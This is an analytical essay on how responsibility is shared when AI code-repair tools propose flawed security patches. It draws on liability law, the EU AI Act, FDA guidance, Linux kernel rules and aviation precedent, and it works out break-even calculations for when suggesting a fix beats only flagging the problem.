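Suppose a scanner flags a vulnerability in an online shop's customer search page, and an autofix tool supplies a patch that repairs that page but leaves the export page vulnerable. The reviewer has a quota of 40 alerts a day, or 12 minutes each. She sees a correct placeholder in the patch and approves it, and the alert closes. Two months later, an attacker copies the customer table through the export page and uses the details to empty a customer's bank account.

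| | Part in causing the harm | Practical control | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolmaker | Its model wrote the incomplete patch | Could have made the tool search for other copies of the query, or withhold fixes it could not test | Its contract with the shop probably limits what it owes; it may owe the customer compensation if the law covers her kind of loss |
| Reviewer | Approved the patch | Could have looked for other copies, but would have fallen behind her quota | Customers rarely sue an employee personally, but she could lose her job |
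| Employer | Set the quota and used the tool | Could have lowered the quota or required a test of every page that runs the query | Usually answers for its employees' negligence and for the security of its customers' data |
| Customer | None | None | Can claim, if she finds a law that covers her loss |

The attacker is the most to blame, and a developer wrote the unsafe query. But neither fact explains why the vulnerability was still there after the shop had paid for a tool to find it and a person to check the fix.

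Causation is harder to establish than the table suggests. The patch did not create the hole in the export page, so the toolmaker could argue that the shop was no worse off than if it had received only an alert. The customer could reply that the closed alert stopped anyone from looking further. A court would have to decide whether a developer working from the alert alone would have noticed the export page. Causation would be easier to establish if the patch had deleted a security check, because it would then have made the program less safe.

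Toolmakers' documentation assigns the checking to the user. Microsoft's *Copilot Autofix for code scanning* warns that suggestions "aren't guaranteed to be correct, complete, or secure" and tells users to review the change, test it and bring in more reviewers if necessary. GitHub describes its standard version as producing a single fix "which you review and apply yourself". GitHub also turns the feature on by default wherever a repository uses CodeQL, so a team can start receiving fixes before deciding who will check them.

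These instructions are sensible, but they require a thorough review without allowing time for it. In the example, only the employer could provide that time.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the person operating it can take the blame despite having had little control over it, while the technology keeps its good reputation. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

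One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made a serious mistake, but they made it because of a misleading display, and the plant's managers had kept the reactor running despite knowing about clogged filters.

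Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people, is a more complicated case. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he needed to lower it. The nose rose so far that the computer treated the angle reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. News reports concentrated on the pilots, but Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

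Elish also discusses a case in which the manufacturer, rather than the operators, got the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating that it had delivered no dose, so the operators had no way of knowing. Investigators had months to find the software fault before the press took up the story. Elish concludes that operators are most at risk of being blamed just after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has examined the whole system.

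The reviewer at the online shop is exposed to blame in the same way. The project's history immediately shows who approved the patch, but it probably doesn't show her quota or how much of the code the model had seen.

Elish writes about how the public assigns blame, not about who is legally liable. She chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they don't show how often operators take undeserved blame. The idea also applies less well to code review than to a cockpit, because a reviewer normally has no emergency to deal with, can read the whole program, and can wait to merge the patch.

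### Approval as a professional duty

Some people would say that the reviewer is responsible because checking the patch was her job. Engineers sign off drawings and pharmacists check prescriptions, and other people rely on those approvals. If approving a patch carried no responsibility, the toolmaker could rely on the reviewer to find mistakes while the reviewer relied on the tool not to make them. Elish notes that US federal aviation regulations similarly make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation, no matter how much of the flight the autopilot handles.

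This argument is right about a reviewer who approves patches without opening them. She could have refused, and by approving them she told her colleagues that someone had looked. The argument is much weaker when her employer made a proper check impossible. A pharmacist who has to approve a prescription every ten seconds still has a duty to the patient, but nobody could perform it at the pace the pharmacy has set.

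A fair test is whether a competent reviewer with the same time, information and authority would probably have stopped the patch. She would often catch a flaw that is visible in the changed lines, but may well miss one in a file the patch doesn't touch if she has 12 minutes for the review. Professionals may do better than the students in Eladawy and colleagues' experiment, most of whom submitted a faulty patch after receiving a wrong one. But if most competent people would miss a flaw under the same conditions, missing it is poor evidence of personal negligence.

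The reviewer may also have a duty to say that the quota is unsafe. If she says so and the employer keeps the quota, much more of the responsibility belongs to the employer.

### Defensive acceptance

Fear of blame can also push people towards accepting fixes. If a developer rejects a suggested fix and an attacker later uses the vulnerability, there will be a record that the tool found the problem and that this developer turned down its fix. A developer who accepts a bad fix can at least say that they followed the tool their employer chose. Accepting a fix to avoid blame is defensive acceptance, similar to a doctor ordering an unnecessary test in case a patient sues.

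Suppose a reviewer thinks a fix has a 60% chance of being wrong but expects twice as much blame for rejecting a good fix as for accepting a bad one. Her expected blame is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for accepting it and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for rejecting it, so accepting is safer for her even though she thinks the fix is probably wrong. She could avoid the choice by writing a better fix herself, if she has time.

Software can add to this pressure. According to Microsoft, dismissing an alert in Azure DevOps requires a project administrator's permissions. Merging a suggested fix, which can also close the alert, needs only the team's ordinary review. The restriction stops developers from hiding real vulnerabilities, but a developer who believes an alert is false may find it easier to merge an unnecessary fix than to get the alert dismissed.

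Some evidence, though from medicine, suggests that people blame those who reject a machine's advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting an AI's recommendation of standard care than for rejecting it, but rejecting a recommendation of unusual care gave the doctor no similar protection. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025) found that mock jurors were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had caught the abnormality that the radiologist missed.

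These experiments suggest that the fear of blame is reasonable. They don't show that this fear changes what doctors do, and no study appears to have tested whether developers accept fixes to avoid blame. Researchers could test this by telling a random half of reviewers that their managers will never see which fixes they rejected, and comparing how many planted bad fixes each half accepts.

### The EU's product liability rules

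The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of negligence. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The directive counts software as a product. Its introductory text, reproduced by Lexaris, includes software used over the internet and treats AI providers as manufacturers.

Several of its rules are useful to someone harmed by a bad fix:

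- A manufacturer cannot use a contract to escape liability to the injured person, so a disclaimer in the documentation would not block the claim.
- Carelessness by a third party does not reduce what the manufacturer owes. The injured person's own fault can.
- In deciding whether a product meant to prevent damage is defective, a court must consider its failure to do so.
- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect too difficult to prove, the court can presume one, provided the claimant shows that it is likely.

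The warnings may still help the toolmaker. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and its instructions affect that expectation.

Even so, the shop's customer would probably get nothing under these rules. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The attacker copied her data without destroying it, and money missing from a bank account is probably a kind of financial loss that the directive does not cover. She may have a better claim against the shop under data protection law, which the directive leaves in place. The shop can't claim under the directive either, because only natural persons can, and the directive excludes property and data used for professional purposes.

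The result changes if the same kind of tool writes a bad patch for a home infusion pump, and the pump gives a patient an overdose. The patient's injury is covered, and the pump's manufacturer is liable if the faulty software made the pump defective. The manufacturer can't reduce the compensation by blaming the toolmaker.

It is less clear whether the patient could claim from the toolmaker. The directive also makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable, and a component can be intangible. But the introductory text excludes "the mere source code of software" from the definition of a product, and a suggested patch is source code when it leaves the tool. The patient's lawyer could argue that the tool itself is the defective product. No court has yet decided this under the new rules.

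### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems (the European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text). Providers must supply these systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand the systems' limits, disregard or override their output, and remain aware of automation bias. The article names this bias explicitly, with particular reference to systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions.

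These duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as some in recruitment and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Most systems on the market before those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

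Most code-repair tools will probably fall outside Article 14. A tool that patches an online shop, for example, is not on the high-risk list. The 2026 regulation also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software meant solely for user assistance, automation or convenience doesn't count. An AI system that recommends treatments is much more likely to be covered.

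For the systems it does cover, the article requires less than it first appears to, because making people aware of automation bias does not necessarily reduce it. The warning that Kupfer and colleagues tested did not significantly improve people's choices. *Automation bias in the AI Act* predicts that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. It also criticises the law for concentrating on providers and neglecting the design and working conditions that also cause the bias. The shop's quota is one such condition.

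Article 14 is stricter about identifying people from biometric data such as their faces. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately confirm it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. The general rule requires only that people be able to check a result and reject it, while this rule requires them to do the check.

### One recommendation or several, according to the FDA

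The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has changed its position on software that gives a doctor a single recommendation. American law exempts clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The third is that the software supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, and the fourth is that the professional can independently review the basis for those recommendations and need not rely mainly on the software.

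Innolitics reproduces the FDA's 2022 guidance on these criteria. The FDA issued a new version on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January with the current one, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

| | 2022 | 29 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A single, specific recommendation | Fails the third criterion, so the software is a device | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
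| A list of options | Can meet the third criterion | Can meet the third criterion |
| Advice for urgent decisions | Fails the third and fourth criteria | Fails the fourth criterion |
| Automation bias | More likely with a single output, and when time is short | More likely when time is short; the passage about single outputs is gone |

Under the FDA's current guidance, software that gives a single recommendation still fails the third criterion and so counts as a device, although the FDA is choosing not to enforce the rules for it. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, says that such software can avoid being classified as a device, but it analyses the earlier 6 January version.

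*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation for the FDA by Faruq and Deoras (2026), includes the agency's example of software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The FDA would not enforce the device rules against this software, but it would if the software also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection.

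The new policy removes developers' reason to pad a good recommendation with worse alternatives. But it depends on knowing that only one option is appropriate. If the software has overlooked a second reasonable antibiotic, that condition isn't met, and a doctor who sees a single recommendation is less likely to notice the omission.

Cooley objects that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with only one article, published in 2004 by an aerospace institute. That is a fair criticism of the guidance, although later studies of doctors support the concern much better than the FDA does.

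The guidance affects who is expected to catch mistakes, though it is not binding and doesn't decide who pays when a patient is harmed. Software that qualifies for the exemption can reach hospitals without the FDA's review because a doctor is supposed to be able to check its reasoning. If the doctor has no time to check it, the patient may have neither safeguard.

### The Linux kernel's rules on AI-assisted patches

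The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, hold the person who submits a patch responsible for it. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line that every contribution needs. The submitter must review all AI-generated code, add their own sign-off, and take "full responsibility for the contribution". According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the rules grew out of a 2025 meeting where maintainers agreed that human accountability was non-negotiable.

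Holding the submitter responsible is easier to defend than blaming the shop's reviewer. The submitter chose to use the tool, can test the patch for as long as necessary, and can decide not to send it. An employee working through a queue of alerts may have none of those freedoms, though some kernel developers also work to an employer's deadlines.

"Full responsibility" doesn't mean that the submitter will pay for any damage. The sign-off mainly certifies that the submitter has the right to contribute the code, and the kernel's licence disclaims any warranty. A developer who sends bad patches is more likely to lose the maintainers' trust, which matters a great deal because maintainers decide what to merge.

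The rules also require an "Assisted-by" line when AI has helped. The line originally named the tool and model version. In July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* shortened the main entry to "LLM", arguing that the names gave "free advertising to proprietary software companies" and little useful information. Another proposal that month, *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, would have removed the line but kept the submitter's responsibility. A September copy of the Linux kernel documentation has the shortened version.

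The change does not affect who is responsible, but it could make a faulty tool harder to trace. If one model kept making the same mistake, maintainers could no longer use this line to find its other patches.

### When pilots must follow the machine

All these rules let a person reject the machine's advice. Aviation has an exception, which became much clearer after two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, on 1 July 2002.

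A Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height. The air traffic controller in Zurich noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Russian jet's collision-avoidance system issued an instruction to climb, and the cargo plane's system issued one to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing about the systems' instructions. The cargo crew followed their system, so both aircraft descended. They collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people on board.

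Responsibility for the crash extended beyond the Russian crew, who rejected a correct instruction, and the controller, who gave a dangerous one. German investigators found that the international rules and the operators' instructions for the system were incomplete and partly contradictory. The controller was alone, covering two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance work had disabled part of his warning and telephone equipment. His employer had tolerated single-person night shifts for years. In 2004, a man who had lost his wife and children in the crash killed the controller. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four of the air traffic company's employees, including managers, of negligent homicide.

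International rules now require pilots to follow the collision-avoidance system's instruction immediately, even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. This is defensible mainly because the systems on the two aircraft coordinate directly, so that if one instructs its crew to climb, the other instructs its crew to descend. A pilot who does the opposite of what the system instructs also makes the other crew's instruction dangerous. The rule works best when every pilot knows that the others will follow it too.

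The system also has better information for this one decision than the people it overrules. It measures the other aircraft's height and distance about once a second, while a controller's radar picture updates more slowly and may not show what the systems have advised. The crew has perhaps half a minute, too little time to investigate a disagreement. Because the task is narrow, engineers can also test the system on huge numbers of simulated encounters. A code patch usually has none of these advantages. Nobody else's safety depends on a developer accepting it within seconds, and the developer may have information about the program that the tool lacks.

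Under the aviation rule, once a pilot leaves an assigned height to follow the system, the controller is no longer responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from others affected by the manoeuvre. The pilot does not have to justify obeying, and the system's designers and regulators have to make sure its instructions are safe to follow. After Überlingen, engineers improved the system's ability to reverse an instruction when the other aircraft moves the wrong way. With that improvement, the system could have told the cargo crew to climb.

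## When is proposing a fix safer than only flagging the problem?

Proposing a fix is safer than only flagging the problem when the tool is usually right, when people would soon notice a wrong fix, or when the problem would otherwise go unrepaired for months. It is more dangerous when a wrong fix looks correct and people stop watching the problem. A short calculation gives the share of fixes that must be correct for proposing them to be safer, although the best available data for it come from students.

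### The break-even share

Let q be the share of a tool's suggestions that are correct, and b the share of problems that people repair correctly with only a flag. Let c be their success rate after a correct suggestion and w their success rate after a wrong one. With suggestions, people repair a share qc + (1 − q)w correctly. This is better than a flag alone when

qc + (1 − q)w > b

or, rearranged,

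q > (b − w) / (c − w)

The student experiment by Eladawy and colleagues gives b = 15/40 = 0.375, c = 44/45 = 0.978 (for correct fixes from a tool) and w = 8/40 = 0.2, so the break-even value of q is 0.175 / 0.778, or 22.5%. A tool whose fixes were wrong three times out of four would still have helped these students fix slightly more bugs.

The same counts show what else would have happened. The table applies them to 1,000 bugs, with rounded results.

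| | Repaired correctly | Wrong fix that passes the tests | Still visibly broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag alone | 375 | 150 | 475 |
| Suggestions, 25% correct | 394 | 506 | 99 |
| Suggestions, 50% correct | 589 | 338 | 74 |
| Suggestions, 80% correct | 822 | 135 | 43 |

At 25%, the tool adds 19 correct repairs and 356 false ones. Few teams would want that trade, so the break-even value needs to account for false repairs.

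### A penalty for false repairs

A team that knows a bug is still there can restrict access to the feature, watch for attacks or try again. After a false repair it is likely to do none of these. Suppose that a correct repair is worth 1 point, a bug that is still visibly broken 0, and a wrong fix that passes the tests −k. The penalty applies whether a person or a tool wrote the fix. With the students' rates of such fixes (15% with no suggestion, 67.5% with a wrong one and none with a correct one from a tool), the condition becomes

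q > (0.175 + 0.525k) / (0.778 + 0.675k)

| Penalty for a false repair (k) | Share of suggestions that must be correct |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22.5% |
| 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 | 48% |
| 2 | 58% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 72% |

The requirement never rises above 78%, however large the penalty. Above that level, suggestions lead to fewer false repairs than a flag alone, because the students also wrote some wrong fixes on their own.

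1Password judged 26% of patches to be clean fixes, which would be barely enough with no penalty and too few once the penalty k exceeded about 0.08. With wrong guidance, the clean share was 15%, too low at any penalty. But those were raw patches, and a team could reject some of them with tests. The students' wrong suggestions had all passed the tests, so a fairer comparison is with the test-passing patches in Yu, Shi and colleagues' study, of which about 52% proved correct. At that rate, suggestions are worthwhile only if the harm from a false repair is less than about 1.3 times the benefit of a correct one. For a serious vulnerability, many security teams would put the harm higher.

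### How far to trust these numbers

The thresholds are rough even for students. If three more of the 40 students with a wrong suggestion had succeeded, the 22.5% threshold would fall to 14%, and if three fewer had, it would rise to 29%. In Tao and colleagues' older experiment, the success rate was 48% with the bug's location alone, 71% with a higher-ranked patch and 33% with a lower-ranked one. Those rates give a higher break-even value of 0.15 / 0.38, or 39%.

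The bugs were also unusual. Eladawy and colleagues selected nine of 395 bugs, keeping only those for which the tools had produced both a correct and a wrong patch. They excluded any that needed changes in several places or more than half an hour's work, so many serious vulnerabilities would not have qualified.

Experienced maintainers would probably do better with a flag alone (say b = 0.7) and recover from more wrong suggestions (say w = 0.5). With c unchanged, the break-even value is then 42%, because experts gain less from a correct fix. If they caught every wrong fix and then did as well as with a flag alone, w would equal b, and the only harm from even a poor tool would be wasted time.

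Tools also tend to succeed on easy problems, which people would often have fixed anyway. The formula uses the same b for every problem, so it overstates what those correct suggestions add. It may also overstate how many correct repairs the wrong suggestions prevent, since people would have failed to fix many of the hard problems. A company can avoid these difficulties by measuring all four quantities on its own alerts, with its own developers.

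### The backlog of unfixed flaws

Each student had about half an hour per bug and no other work. Real maintainers may never get around to a flag, which makes b much lower than in any experiment.

Project Glasswing shows how large the gap between reported and fixed flaws can become. Anthropic's project gives security researchers access to its most capable models to find and fix vulnerabilities. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that on 2 November Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. On those figures, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. The count comes from the security company VulnCheck, whose *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 15 new fixes since early September.

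The true backlog is probably smaller. Anthropic rarely updates the ledger, and VulnCheck itself found 442 catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger lists as fixed. Anthropic added roughly half of the unresolved entries after early September, so maintainers may have had little time to fix them. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger also omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and quietly patch.

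Attaching a patch to each report would help only if writing patches were the main cause of the delay. Often the slow part is confirming that the flaw is real. By October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and had manually reviewed only about 6,000. It also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, assessed 34 reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability. Six were real but minor, and nine were still undecided. Even if every report had come with a perfect patch, at most 15 of the 34 patches (44%) could have repaired a vulnerability, and the other 19 would have given Stenberg more code to review.

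Maintainers were already short of time in the spring. According to eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, some had asked Anthropic to slow down, although a serious bug took only about two weeks to fix on average. Large companies coped better. Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Such a company employs people who know the code and can test a patch before shipping it, which many open-source projects can't afford.

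### What delay does to the break-even value

VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 vulnerabilities, so waiting to fix a flaw is usually harmless. But an exploited flaw can do serious damage, so it is useful to compare how long each approach leaves a flaw open.

In an invented example, a flaw stays open for 10 weeks if the tool only flags it. If the tool also suggests a fix, the team patches the flaw in one week, but a wrong patch still closes the alert, and nobody finds the remaining hole for a year. If q is the share of fixes that are correct, the flaw stays open for an average of q + 52(1 − q) weeks, which is less than 10 only if q is at least 83%. If the flaw would have stayed open for 40 weeks with only a flag, 24% is enough.

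Keeping the alert open until an independent test confirms the fix makes an even bigger difference. If the test catches a wrong fix at once and the team then takes its usual 10 weeks, the flaw is open for 11 weeks. The suggestion then shortens the average exposure if more than 10% of the fixes are correct. This depends on the test catching wrong fixes and on the team still having someone to fix the flaw.

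### Delay and haste in the PHP repair

In October 2026, the developers of PHP released emergency patches for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that let attackers run code on a web server without logging in. One of them had been known since 2024. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that the security team could not agree on a fix. Some options might break existing programs or create a new way to crash servers, and others would have required changes to many third-party extensions. The work kept stalling because the team "feared the repercussions of shipping the wrong choice" and nobody knew how to exploit the flaw.

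Testing each candidate patch against hundreds of extensions might have settled that argument by showing the team which programs each patch broke, but a tool that proposed one more patch would not have settled it.

The PHP flaws first drew serious attention in August, about two months before the patches came out, and researchers using AI later found a way to exploit them. Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the release, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Website operators then spent release day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had installed. A suggested fix could have saved them hours, since the patch existed and the remaining work was mostly routine.

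AsiaOne's *Hacking attempts surge as companies, governments rush to patch PHP flaws* (2026) describes how some governments took websites offline as a precaution. This protected the sites without leading anyone to think the flaw was gone. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, concludes that the world largely avoided mass hacking. The rush to patch is hard to judge in hindsight, because the outcome would be the same whether the patching worked or the danger was exaggerated. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted.

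The hurry also caused problems. On 17 November, a classified network at the US National Security Agency went offline. The director of national intelligence blamed patching after the PHP alert, saying that some systems did "not come back up", though the agency described the work as routine maintenance. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) also reports that Microsoft traced its worldwide outage on 11 November partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer. A bad fix can therefore run for months before it fails, so a few days without trouble after installation are weak evidence that it is safe. Neither case is known to have involved an AI-written patch, but one installed the same way could fail the same way.

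An emergency patch may not end the risk either. In late November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another flaw that gave attackers a similar way in. The October patches may have worked as their developers intended, but anyone who had stopped watching that part of PHP would have been unprepared.

### The conditions that favour each choice

**Test strength** affects q most directly, but good tests are often missing when a tool needs them. Eladawy and colleagues cite research on industrial software in which 90% of defects had no test that exposed the bug until after a person had fixed it. A tool with no independent way to check its fix should usually only flag the problem and give the evidence for its diagnosis.

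Expert reviewers can recover from a bad suggestion, and they lose less if the tool withholds its fix because they are more likely to find one themselves. Beginners may gain the most from a correct fix and be the most easily misled by a wrong one, so the tool's accuracy matters more for them.

A team that can undo a change in minutes can risk a fix that might break something. Being able to undo changes helps much less when a fix leaves the vulnerability open, because nobody will undo a change that seems to work. These false repairs do more harm if the tool closes the alert as soon as the scanner finds nothing, and less if it keeps the alert open until someone has run an independent test.

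Time pressure can favour either choice, because it makes an unrepaired flaw more dangerous but leaves less time to catch a wrong fix. When attacks have begun and no well-tested fix exists, the safest suggestion may be a temporary measure, such as disabling the affected feature, while the alert stays open.

### A dependency update, a memory flaw and a drug order

When an outside package has a vulnerability, the tool should normally propose the update that fixes it. The package's developers have already written and tested the fix, the project can run its own tests, and it can usually reinstall the old version if something breaks. Updates can still go wrong. Ubuntu issued *USN-7648-3* (2025), a second update for three older versions of PHP, because an earlier security patch had broken something, but that failure was noticeable and had a simple remedy. Installing an update on one server before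 the rest would limit the damage, even in an emergency. If the update converts stored data to a format that the old version can't read, it is better for the tool to only flag the problem and for a person to plan the update.

Memory-safety flaws need more caution. They arise when a program reads or writes memory that it should not, for instance after releasing that memory for another use. A patch can stop the known crash and leave the flaw:

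```c
char *name = user->name;            // second pointer to the same memory
free(user->name);                   // release the memory
user->name = NULL;                  // added by the patch
if (user->name) puts(user->name);   // check added by the patch
puts(name);                         // still reads the released memory
```

A test that triggered the crash through `user->name` would now pass. Mierczuk and colleagues found that models often added such fragile checks. Few reviewers can trace every pointer in a large C program, and an attacker can exploit the remaining flaw without causing a visible failure. Attackers also study published patches to find the flaws behind them, according to a Google report that Grantham-Philips and colleagues describe. An incomplete patch in a public project could therefore lead attackers to a flaw that the project's users believe is fixed.

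The tool should first flag the problem, with a diagnosis and an input that reproduces the fault. It can also offer a draft patch, but the alert should stay open until someone who knows the code has reviewed the patch and new attacks on it have failed. If the flaw is already under attack, disabling the affected feature allows time for this review and testing.

A drug order is different again, because nobody can take back a dose once the patient has received it. Suppose a doctor orders a standard dose for a patient whose kidneys clear the drug slowly. If an agreed formula gives the right dose, and the software has the patient's current weight and kidney results, it can reasonably suggest that dose and show those inputs beside it, so the doctor can see if the weight is a year old. If the right treatment depends on an uncertain diagnosis, or on something the patient said that nobody recorded,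 it is safer to flag the danger and leave the choice to the doctor. The software should also hold the order if a short delay is safe, which it may not be with an urgent antibiotic.

In Goddard's experiment with general practitioners, computer advice corrected the prescription in about 13% of cases and introduced an error in about 5%. The advice therefore did more good than harm unless the average new error was more than about 2.6 times as harmful as the average error it prevented. The experiment compared advice with no advice, not with a warning, and the ratio of harms could easily be higher for a drug where a small overdose can kill.
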